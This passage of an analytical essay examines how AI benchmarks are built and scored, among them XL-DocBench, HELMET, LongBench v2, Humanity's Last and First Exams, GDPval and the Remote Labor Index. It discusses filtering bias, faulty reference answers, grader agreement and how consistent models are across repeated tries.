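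Retrieval can also make a model less likely to report that the answer is missing. *XL-DocBench* contrasts MDocAgent's 22.0% on unanswerable questions with scores above 78% for several models that read extracted text. That comparison exaggerates the effect because the high scores come from other models. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, had room for only about 102,000 tokens, less than half the length of the average document. A model that hasn't received the relevant page will often report that there is no answer, which is correct when the question is unanswerable. GPT-5.2 with page images had the highest score on unanswerable questions, 88.3%, but it got only about 12% of the answerable ones right.

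It is fairer to compare results for the same model, and GPT-5.4 still fell sharply, from 70.6% with extracted text to 22.0% with MDocAgent. The researchers think that partly relevant pages lead the model to answer. The marking may also contribute, since a model first extracts a final answer from each agent's reply and could miss a hedged refusal. Retrieval doesn't always cause such a large drop, though. With SimpleDoc, GPT-5.4 lost only about 10 points, and the open model Kimi-K2.5 improved from 39.7% to 55.6%.

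### Finding the evidence and keeping a full list

The best score by any system was 35.8% on ranking questions, 36.4% on set difference questions, and 30.8% on coverage questions, which depend on whether a set is complete. The best scores were higher on aggregation questions (51.1%) and on counterfactual questions (55.2%), which ask how a result would change under a different assumption. Judging by the percentages, there were only 47 aggregation and 58 counterfactual questions, so these two scores have margins of error of 13 or 14 points, but the gap between them and the ranking and coverage scores is probably real.

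The researchers conclude that models can calculate reasonably well once they have the evidence, but struggle to keep track of a set of candidates. Suppose a question asks which of ten subsidiaries had the third-highest costs, and a system finds each subsidiary's figure 90% of the time. If the misses are independent, it finds all ten only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). One missing figure can change the answer, even if the system ranks the rest correctly.

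We can't tell from the scores alone whether a system missed a page or lost track of what it had read. A direct test, which none of the three methods includes, would be to give the model only the pages that the experts marked. If ranking scores then rose to the level of the counterfactual scores, the problem was finding the pages.

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an explicit list helps. Its system summarises what each document contributes to the question, then summarises each document again in light of the other summaries. It then designs a table or other structure for the facts, fills it in from every document and has a model analyse the result with code. On two benchmarks with large document collections, the system beat the best of nine other methods by about 20 and 8 points. Most of the methods, including the new one, ran on the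 same small model.

One of the paper's examples asks how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and while he was there. In Bram Stoker's novel, a ship's captain records his crew disappearing one by one without knowing that Dracula is aboard, and a newspaper later reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm. All nine other methods missed these deaths. One of them, which keeps running notes, found the deaths in its search but dropped them before it reached the passages that link them to Dracula. However, the new system differs from the other methods in several ways, so its lead can't all be credited to the table.

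### Whether synthetic scores predict realistic ones: HELMET

Synthetic tests are much cheaper than tests that need 194 experts, so it matters how well they predict results on realistic tasks. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running 59 models on seven categories of task at five lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. One category is synthetic retrieval, and the others include answering questions about novels and film scripts, summarising legal documents and answering with citations.

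Yen and colleagues compared the rankings of 35 of the models on different tasks at 128,000 tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tasks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The plain needle test had an average correlation of 0.68 with five realistic categories, and RULER had 0.75. Yen and colleagues recommend a third kind of test for quick checks, in which the model answers factual questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Its average correlation was 0.78.

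They call simple synthetic tasks poor predictors, which is a little harsh. One of the five categories, learning to sort texts from thousands of labelled examples, correlates weakly with everything, including the other realistic tasks. Without it, RULER's average correlation rises to 0.81. The gap between RULER and the recommended test is also far too small to trust with 35 models.

Two tasks can rank models similarly even when their scores differ widely. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 95.2% on HELMET's synthetic retrieval tasks at 128,000 tokens, close to GPT-4o's 99.9%. On answering with citations, it scored 2.9, while GPT-4o scored 44.3. A developer who looked only at the retrieval scores would have thought the two models almost equal.

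The correlations also come from old models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the strongest, and many models in the group still failed synthetic tests. Nearly all current leading models do well on the easier synthetic tests, so their scores differ too little to be a useful basis for prediction.

### A human baseline with a time limit: LongBench v2

LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Bai and colleagues asked 97 people, most of them students or graduates of leading universities, to upload documents they had read or used and write questions about them. Contributors were paid extra for long documents and hard questions. Reviewers with relevant training answered 53.7% of the questions correctly. The best model at the time, o1-preview, scored 57.7%, which Bai and colleagues describe as surpassing human experts.

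The reviewers had little time, however. The median text has 54,000 words, which takes more than three and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers could search the files, and after 15 minutes they could answer "I don't know", which they did for 8% of the questions. They earned a flat 25 yuan per question, so they had little reason to keep reading. On questions about several academic papers, they typically spent about six minutes and scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues also sent questions back for revision if a reviewer answered them correctly within three minutes, so the final set has fewer questions that people find easy.

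The 53.7% is therefore a baseline for people who search a document briefly. A lawyer with a day to read the contract would presumably do much better, and we can't tell from o1-preview's score how the model would compare with that lawyer.

Newer models have widened the lead over the hurried reviewers. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported LongBench v2 scores of 69.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 67.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.3% for its own Qwen3.8-Max. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the differences are too small to rank the three models. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't lead Opus 4.8 here as it did on MRCR, the synthetic test of telling similar replies apart, where it scored 93.8% to Opus 4.8's 83.2%.

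Bai and colleagues told the question writers for LongBench v2 to avoid simple retrieval, and some questions ask for the killer in a detective novel or the order of events in a story. *LEAPS* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, nevertheless describes LongBench v2 as a test of recall only, like MRCR. The question writers also had to avoid questions that involved counting large numbers, so a high score is little evidence that a model would do well on OOLONG.

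### What real documents add and what they cost

Real documents have headings, footnotes and cross-references that a system can use to locate information. They also contain plausible wrong answers, such as last year's revenue or the same table for another subsidiary. Results from Yen and colleagues suggest that these distractors matter. Scores on the plain needle test had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on questions about novels. The correlation rose to 0.81 when distracting needles were added, and was 0.88 for a test that surrounds the right passages with others on related subjects.

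One drawback of real documents is that a model may already know the text. GPT-4o scored 33.1% on LongBench v2 without seeing any documents and 50.1% with them. On questions about a single document, the two scores were 40.0% and 48.6%, so the document added less than 9 points. Some of the 40% comes from guessing, and some may come from clues in the answer options.

Test designers have several ways to limit how much prior knowledge helps a model. HELMET includes novels with the characters' names changed, though a model might still recognise the plot. XL-DocBench filters out questions that a model can answer without the document. However, the filter can catch only what that model knows, and later models may have trained on the documents, which are public. *SynthDocBench* (2026) instead uses 200 synthetic reports, which are less realistic.

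The correct answer to a question about a real document is also harder to establish than a magic number in an essay. When Bai and colleagues rechecked 70 of their questions, they found two that were not completely correct. They estimate an error rate of about 3%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 10%.

Automatic marking also adds errors. In one test in *RidgeFill* (2026), a model scored 38.6% on LongBench v2, but the official script could not extract an answer from 189 of its 503 responses. The model got about 62% of the rest right. Summaries are even harder to mark. On one of HELMET's summarising tasks, GPT-4o scored 17.0 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.3 on a common measure based on shared words. When a model grader checked the summaries' claims against a reference, they scored 32.9 and 15.3. For summaries of novels, this grader agreed well with people about whether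 a summary's claims were right, and somewhat less well about what the summary had left out.

### What a high score would justify

A score of 86% on XL-DocBench would be good evidence that the tested model, with the reading or search method it used, can usually find short, checkable answers in long public documents in English, even when the evidence is on several pages. It would not show that the system notices when an answer is missing. Only 14% of the questions are unanswerable, so a system could reach 86% by getting every other question right and never saying that an answer is missing. A compliance department that relied on such a system could get an invented rule whenever the regulations didn't cover a case.

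The best method also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. With GPT-5.4, MDocAgent beats plain extracted text only if that share is below about 10%, while SimpleDoc beats plain text up to a share of about 50%. A firm choosing between these methods could estimate the share from questions its staff have already researched, and include the unanswerable ones in its own test.

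## Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam

XL-DocBench discarded 585 draft questions as too easy. Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are hard even for experts, and Humanity's First Exam, whose questions most people find easy, take this kind of selection much further. Both looked for questions that models got wrong, so neither is a fair sample of expert questions or of easy ones, and their scores are easy to misread.

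### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 items

MMLU was saturated, with the best models scoring above 90%. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, set out to build a much harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes how nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in over a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and anyone whose question was accepted could become a co-author. In January 2026 the journal Nature published a version of the paper as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

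Every question has a short answer that a computer can check. Multiple-choice questions with at least five options make up 24% of the exam, and the rest need an exact answer. For example, one contributor asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports.

A program first screened each question by putting it to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were leading models at the time. Questions without an image also went to two more models. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that might have been a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

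Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organisers and a group of trained reviewers picked the best. The exam now has 2,500 public questions, and the organisers keep a private set. A model that has memorised the public answers should do noticeably worse on the private questions.

### Why the first scores were so low

The table shows the scores at the launch in early 2025.

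| Model | Used to filter the questions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7 |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6 |
| o1 | yes | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (items without images) | no | 8.5 |
| o3-mini (items without images) | no | 13.4 |

Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design. Filtering can lower scores considerably. A model that always solves 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 on half its tries would score 70% on the whole collection. One round of filtering out the questions it answers correctly removes the 600 and about 100 of the uncertain ones, which leaves 300. The same model then solves about 50 of those, or 17%. Only the 70% describes how it does on the questions that experts submitted.

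We don't know what the unfiltered score on the Last Exam would have been. But if only 13,000 questions came out of 70,000 attempts, at least one model was presumably right in most of the other attempts. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% therefore doesn't mean it could answer only one expert question in 37.

The example also shows why the models in the filter didn't all score zero. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so some items passed the filter because a model happened to get them wrong. Phan and colleagues chose to keep these items and warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

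GPT-4o even scored lower than random guessing could. If all the multiple-choice items had five options, a program that guessed at random on those and left the rest blank would score about 4.8%. The filter is a likely reason here too, because it kept multiple-choice items that nearly all the models had answered wrongly, and the models probably chose many of the same wrong options again.

The filter may also have distorted the ranking. On items without images, o1 scored 7.8% and o3-mini scored 13.4%. But almost all of these items were included only after o1 had failed them, while o3-mini was not part of the filter, so some of the gap may come from how the organisers built the exam. Being outside the filter did not always help much, however. Grok 2 was also outside it and scored only 3.0%, probably because questions that several models fail tend to be hard for others too.

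Phan and colleagues also had each model state its confidence in every answer. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy, called calibration error, was between 73 and 89 percentage points. They read this as a sign that models make up answers when they should admit uncertainty. Choosing questions that models got wrong could also produce much of this gap. A model that is 80% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right is perfectly calibrated. If a tester keeps only the 200 it got wrong, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. To measure how overconfident a model is in general, a tester needs questions that weren't chosen because the model got them wrong.

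Newer models do far better. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 of the exam's physics items. Together the three models answered correctly 65% of the time, while no model had scored above 15.3% in physics when the exam launched. The comparison is rough because Yeadon and colleagues selected the items and corrected some of the reference answers, but that alone can't explain a 50-point difference.

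### How the filter collects wrong reference answers

If a reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the item as if it were hard.

Suppose that experts write 1,000 items and make a mistake in the reference answers of 50, or 5%. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound items and never match the wrong answers. The filter removes the 760 sound items that the models solved and keeps the other 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. The faulty share is now

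$$\frac{50}{190 + 50} \approx 0.21$$

or 21%, four times what it was, although nobody has made a new mistake. Better models make the problem worse. If they solve 95% of the sound items, only about 48 of those remain beside the 50 faulty ones, and half of the benchmark is wrong.

The example slightly overstates the effect because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the question's author, and the filter then removes the faulty item. Good human review can also help, but if reviewers catch only half of the 50 faulty items and reject no sound ones, about 12% of the remaining items are still faulty.

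The Last Exam's reviewers had little chance to catch such errors. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes and did not require reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take longer, as it would for most people checking a graduate-level derivation. The organisers therefore relied on later checks. They paid a bounty for reports of errors and recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

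Even very careful question writers would have had trouble avoiding the problem. If the 70,000 attempts are counted as separate questions, which is only roughly right, the filter removed about 81% of them. At that rate, if writers got only 3.5% of their answers wrong, 16% of the questions that passed the filter would be faulty before review.

### What audits of the answers found

Yeadon and colleagues started with the exam's 228 questions on physics and related subjects. They dropped questions that had images, offered answer options or needed only recall, which left 99 problems that required several steps of physical reasoning. They judged the reference answer to be incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of these (16%), and reported the errors to the organisers. The result may not hold for other kinds of question, and even for questions like these the margin of error is about 7 percentage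 points either way.

Other items had no single right answer. One is a metal fatigue calculation that depends on the maximum number of load cycles considered. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model can be marked wrong for a reasonable choice. Three more are set in imaginary universes whose rules are too loosely specified to determine the answer.

Yeadon and colleagues kept 79 problems for their main study and corrected the reference answers of 14. Under the original answers, a physicist who solved all 79 could have scored at most 65, or 82%. Faulty software tests similarly limit the scores that correct code can get on coding benchmarks. Near such a limit, a higher score may mean only that a model makes more of the same mistakes as the benchmark's writers or has seen their answers.

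The organisers ran their own audits. Experts checked 300 questions, the organisers removed or revised items with the kinds of fault they found, and experts then checked a new sample of 300. When a reviewer disagreed with a reference answer, the question's author could reply. The organisers estimate from these audits that experts disagree with the reference answers to 15.4% of the public items. The reviewer may be wrong, so disagreement doesn't prove an error.

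The best-known criticism came in July 2025, when FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, reported that published research contradicts the reference answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology items. One item asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which decayed within about a millisecond, and chemists expect that it would be a solid in bulk.

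In reply, Phan and colleagues carried out another review of biology, chemistry and health items. They found 18% disagreement when several reviewers looked at each item and the item's author could respond. The figure would be 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag an item, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the answer was valid. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

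The point about single reviewers is good and probably explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The point about unpublished experiments is less convincing. Phan and colleagues promise solutions that are "unambiguous and easily verifiable", but if only the contributor can confirm an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that answers differently is wrong. The defence of multiple-choice questions doesn't apply to the 16 physics items either, because they all require an exact answer.

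Experts dispute roughly one public item in six or seven, by the organisers' own figures. Disputed items mattered little when the best model scored 13%, but they could make up most of the failures of a model that scores 80%. The organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to keep updating with corrections and new questions.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Exact-match scoring could also err in the model's favour, by giving credit for a right answer that rests on a bad argument. To study how often this happens, Yeadon and colleagues had each of the three models solve the 79 physics problems in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. For each solution they recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first to contain a false claim. They counted false statements as errors even within an approach the model later dropped, but did not penalise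 the model for trying an approach and dropping it.

Physicists checked 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right, and 79.3% of the time on whether the reasoning contained any error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only about half the time.

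| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No error found | 130 |
| Right | At least one error | 24 |
| Wrong | At least one error | 83 |

Of the 154 right answers, 24 (16%) had an error in the reasoning, but most of these errors were harmless. Eight were in an approach that the model abandoned or a step that it later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to change the requested answer.

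Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. One problem was to count how many of a certain set of values in a physical theory lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the values were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right. The other problem was about how a mute changes the vibration of a violin's bridge. The model explained why one quantity falls, but the question was about a different quantity, which also falls.

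Two lucky answers in 154 is about 1%, so for problems of this kind a right answer is good evidence that the model had a sound argument. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the people and models who labelled the solutions knew the reference answers, and it is easy to overlook a subtle error in a solution that reaches the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues had also removed the multiple-choice and recall questions, where luck or memory plays a larger part. About a quarter of the full exam is multiple-choice, so the 1% doesn't apply to it.

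Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could not submit open-ended questions or requests for a proof, because a computer has to mark the answers. Phan and colleagues write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

### Easy questions in families of four

Language models have since performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and points out that leading models still fail tasks most people consider simple. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 items. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the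 third letter of each word.

Kelly and colleagues started from model failures that people had shared on social media, identified the basic skills involved and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The exam has 136 families of four questions. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout.

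This filter is much weaker than the Last Exam's. An item qualified if the five models made at least one mistake in 20 total tries. If each model gets an item right 97% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%. Many easy items would therefore qualify, so a high score is still possible. Because of the selection, a model with a 3% error rate on the First Exam probably has a lower error rate on everyday requests. Items with wrong reference answers would pass this filter too, but anybody can check the answers, for example by recounting the mugs in a picture.

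Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the items correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it is consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants. Lower scores are expected on this measure because one wrong answer loses the whole family. The same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best.

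All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. The weaker models did nearly as well on that measure, but one of them scored only 18.6% on the strict one. Kelly and colleagues describe the looser measure as the models' ceiling and the strict one as their floor.

The ceiling may be too generous for some of the questions. A model that can't count the mugs properly, but narrows the answer to three numbers and picks one at random each time, will be right at least once in four tries about 80% of the time. The neon sign is a better test in this respect, because there are too many possible lists of colours for a lucky guess to be likely.

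Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of the wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. Because 316 of the 544 items include an image, these items would account for 58% of the errors even if they were no harder than the others. The 73% implies that models failed items with images about twice as often as the others, or more.

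Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because a model can recheck its arithmetic, but if it has seen six mugs as five, more reasoning won't correct the error. For someone who wants to use a model only on text, its results on the 57 text families are therefore a better guide than its overall score.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

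If a model has the same chance $p$ of success on every try, and the tries are independent, its chances over $k$ tries are

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p^k$$

The gap between the two grows quickly. The table gives both as percentages for a model that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 97% of the time.

| Tries | At least once, 80% model | Every time, 80% model | At least once, 97% model | Every time, 97% model |
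|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 97 | 97 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 41.0 | over 99.9 | 88.5 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 10.7 | over 99.9 | 73.7 |
| 30 | over 99.9 | 0.1 | over 99.9 | 40.1 |

After four tries, the two models are almost identical by the first measure, but one is more than twice as good as the other by the second. The first measure may be enough for a mathematician who can check each proof by computer, but not for a hospital that uses a model to read dosage labels.

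These figures are correct only if tries are independent, and real tries seldom are. The three imaginary models below each take a 100-item test and average 97% on a single try.

| How the model succeeds | At least once in four tries (%) | All four tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% of the time on every item | over 99.9 | 88.5 |
| Always on 94 items, half the time on 6 | 99.6 | 94.4 |
| Always on 97 items, never on 3 | 97 | 97 |

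These models get the same single-try score, but they call for different remedies. The model in the top row makes random errors, so running it three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to about 99.7%. This doesn't help the model in the bottom row, which makes the same three mistakes every time, but a firm that knows about those mistakes can give that kind of work to a person.

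Most models are probably somewhere between these extremes, since some items are harder for them than others and a misread image tends to be misread again. Only repeated runs can show where a particular model falls. Repeating one question isn't enough, because a model set to give the same reply to the same prompt will be perfectly consistent whether or not it can do the task. The variants in the First Exam help because a model that can count should also be right when the mugs are in a different place.

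Independence matters again when people use these scores to predict how a model will do on long jobs. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions can fail most multi-step tasks as its errors accumulate. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail more than half of 23-step jobs, since $0.97^{23}$ is just under one half. The calculation assumes that every step is as error-prone as an exam question, that one mistake ruins the job, and that the model never corrects its mistakes. A model that checks its work could do much better, and one that misreads a figure at the start could get every later step wrong. Researchers have to test a model on 23-step jobs to know how often it finishes them.

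## Professional work judged by people: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) test models on whole pieces of paid work that take a professional hours or days. Their results seem to conflict. On GDPval, experts judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's 71% of the time. On the RLI, the same model, at a lower reasoning setting, completed 2.5% of projects to a standard a client would accept.

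### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including software developers, nurses and journalists, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. The paper took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. GPT-4o classified the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency.

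People from those occupations wrote the tasks based on their own past work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task has a request, often reference files, and the expert's own finished work, called the deliverable. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list and look up the international standards it must meet. At least three reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the launch scores come from 220 that OpenAI made public.

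To grade a model, an expert in the task's occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of which was made by a human expert. Graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they saw a task. They could sometimes guess which work came from a model because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

Each comparison is a win, a tie or a loss for the model, and the headline score usually counts ties as successes, which can change the gap between two models. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, split GPT-5.2's 71% into 50% wins and 21% ties. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro had 60% wins and 14% ties, so it leads by 3 points if ties count as successes and by 10 if only wins do.

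Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how well graders agreed. They scored each verdict $H$ as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and defined the agreement between two graders as

$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Agreement between expert graders averaged 71%. Tossing coins would give 50%, so the experts often disagreed about which deliverable was better. A score based on many comparisons can still be fairly stable, but a single verdict is weak evidence of which deliverable is better.

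### How freelance projects became the RLI

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses jobs that people had already done. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The team also found some projects elsewhere online and commissioned a few.

Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The team replaced client names and logos, and checked that the brief and files contained everything needed. Of 550 projects from freelancers, most failed these checks or didn't suit the format. The final set has 240 projects, and the team keeps 230 private to prevent contamination. One project in the set is to make five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, and another is to build a playable web game.

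Graders compare the model's work with the professional's and give it one of three ratings:

1. It does not satisfy the brief as well, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

Three graders vote on each project. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3:

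$$\text{automation rate} = \frac{\text{projects rated 2 or 3}}{\text{all projects}}$$

A model that completes 90% of a project gets no credit if the client would reject the result. Graders must forgive small flaws in the model's work if the professional's work has similar ones.

Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between graders, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure doesn't show that the grading was more reliable, because almost every deliverable was a clear failure. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time. Two further checks are better evidence. The team re-examined every deliverable that graders had accepted, and two authors rechecked 50 rejected ones and found no mistakes. With only 50 checks, the true rate of mistaken rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, and correcting those would raise a score of 2.5% to about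 8%.

### The scores at launch and since

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a professional | 4 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Graders decide | Which deliverable is better | Whether a client would accept the work |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best later score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

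OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes. The company did report results on a different test of professional work, which covers 55 subdomains. Astra scored 59.3% on that test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026). These scores can't be compared with GDPval scores.

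The newer RLI results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects (15.8%), Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 completed 15. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, quotes an earlier version of the results, in which Fable 5's score was 16.1%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but the usual formula gives a margin of about 4.6 percentage points either way for Fable 5, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

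### Why the two scores are so far apart

The greater length of RLI projects probably explains only a small part of the gap. Models did best on GDPval tasks that take a person less than two hours, and worse as the tasks got longer. But on the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Models failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some that take a person hours, such as coding.

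The kind of work probably explains more. Most RLI projects require a model to produce visual or audio work and check it, often in software designed for use with a mouse. At launch, graders marked 45.6% of deliverables as poor in quality and 35.7% as incomplete. One video was 8 seconds long when the client wanted 8 minutes. The few successes were mainly in audio, images, report writing and data visualisation.

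Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding them must have lowered the scores. Suppose the RLI had another 60 writing projects and Fable 5 completed 42 of them. It would then score 80 out of 300, or 27%. The exclusion makes sense for a test that tracks progress on unsolved work, but it makes the RLI a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI can do.

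The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on GDPval's slide presentations but only 14% on its plain-text tasks, so models are not simply good at text and bad at everything else. Attractive layouts, a strength of that model, may have swayed the graders. The plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, so they may just be harder.

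Choosing different occupations can give a third impression. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that selecting fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's value will be concentrated in a few of them. Its benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. When the benchmark launched, the best model scored 12%.

The software around the models, called the scaffold, also differed. At launch, the RLI's computer-use agents had a default time limit of one hour, and no agent could spend more than $30 on a project. According to Brand and Burnham, the RLI team had greatly extended the time limit and added software by the time it tested Opus 4.5, but the model still scored only about 4%. A weak scaffold therefore wasn't the main reason for the low scores.

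For the July results, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The leaderboard shows no older model in this set-up, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models. Elicitation also affects GDPval results. A prompt that told GPT-5, among other things, to inspect its files before submitting them raised its win rate by 5 points.

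### Better than a rival, or good enough for a client

Suppose a café commissions a printed menu with 30 dishes and their allergy warnings. A professional designer produces a menu that is correct but rather cramped.

One model produces a beautiful menu but leaves the nut warning off two cakes. A grader choosing the better menu might still pick the model's, because it is much easier to read and the warnings would take a minute to add. But the same menu would fail an acceptance test, because the café can't put it on the tables as it is.

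A second model's menu gets every dish and warning right, but its typeface is a little duller than the designer's. Most graders would slightly prefer the designer's menu, so the model would lose the comparison. The café would still pay for the model's menu, which could get a 2 under the RLI's rules.

The second case was common on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. Only about 29% of the ratings were bad or worse, including about 3% that were catastrophic, for example because the work gave a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If all its wins and ties were usable, at least $1 - 0.61 \times 0.29 \approx 82\%$ of its work was usable.

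GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the RLI, so the difference in grading doesn't explain the gap. The gap might have been wider if GDPval had used an acceptance rule.

### From a task to a job

A GDPval score of 74% doesn't mean that a model can do 74% of a job or 74% of the jobs. An occupation could qualify with up to 40% of its work done away from a computer, and GDPval tests none of that work. For a nurse, the benchmark may include writing patient notes, but it doesn't include changing a dressing. Patwardhan and colleagues also list desk work that they left out, such as tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge.

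GDPval's prompts also specify exactly what to do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham point out that the RLI also supplies everything a model needs, so missing context can't explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. Both benchmarks differ in this respect from a normal office, where an employee has to work out what the manager wants and which of several spreadsheets is current.

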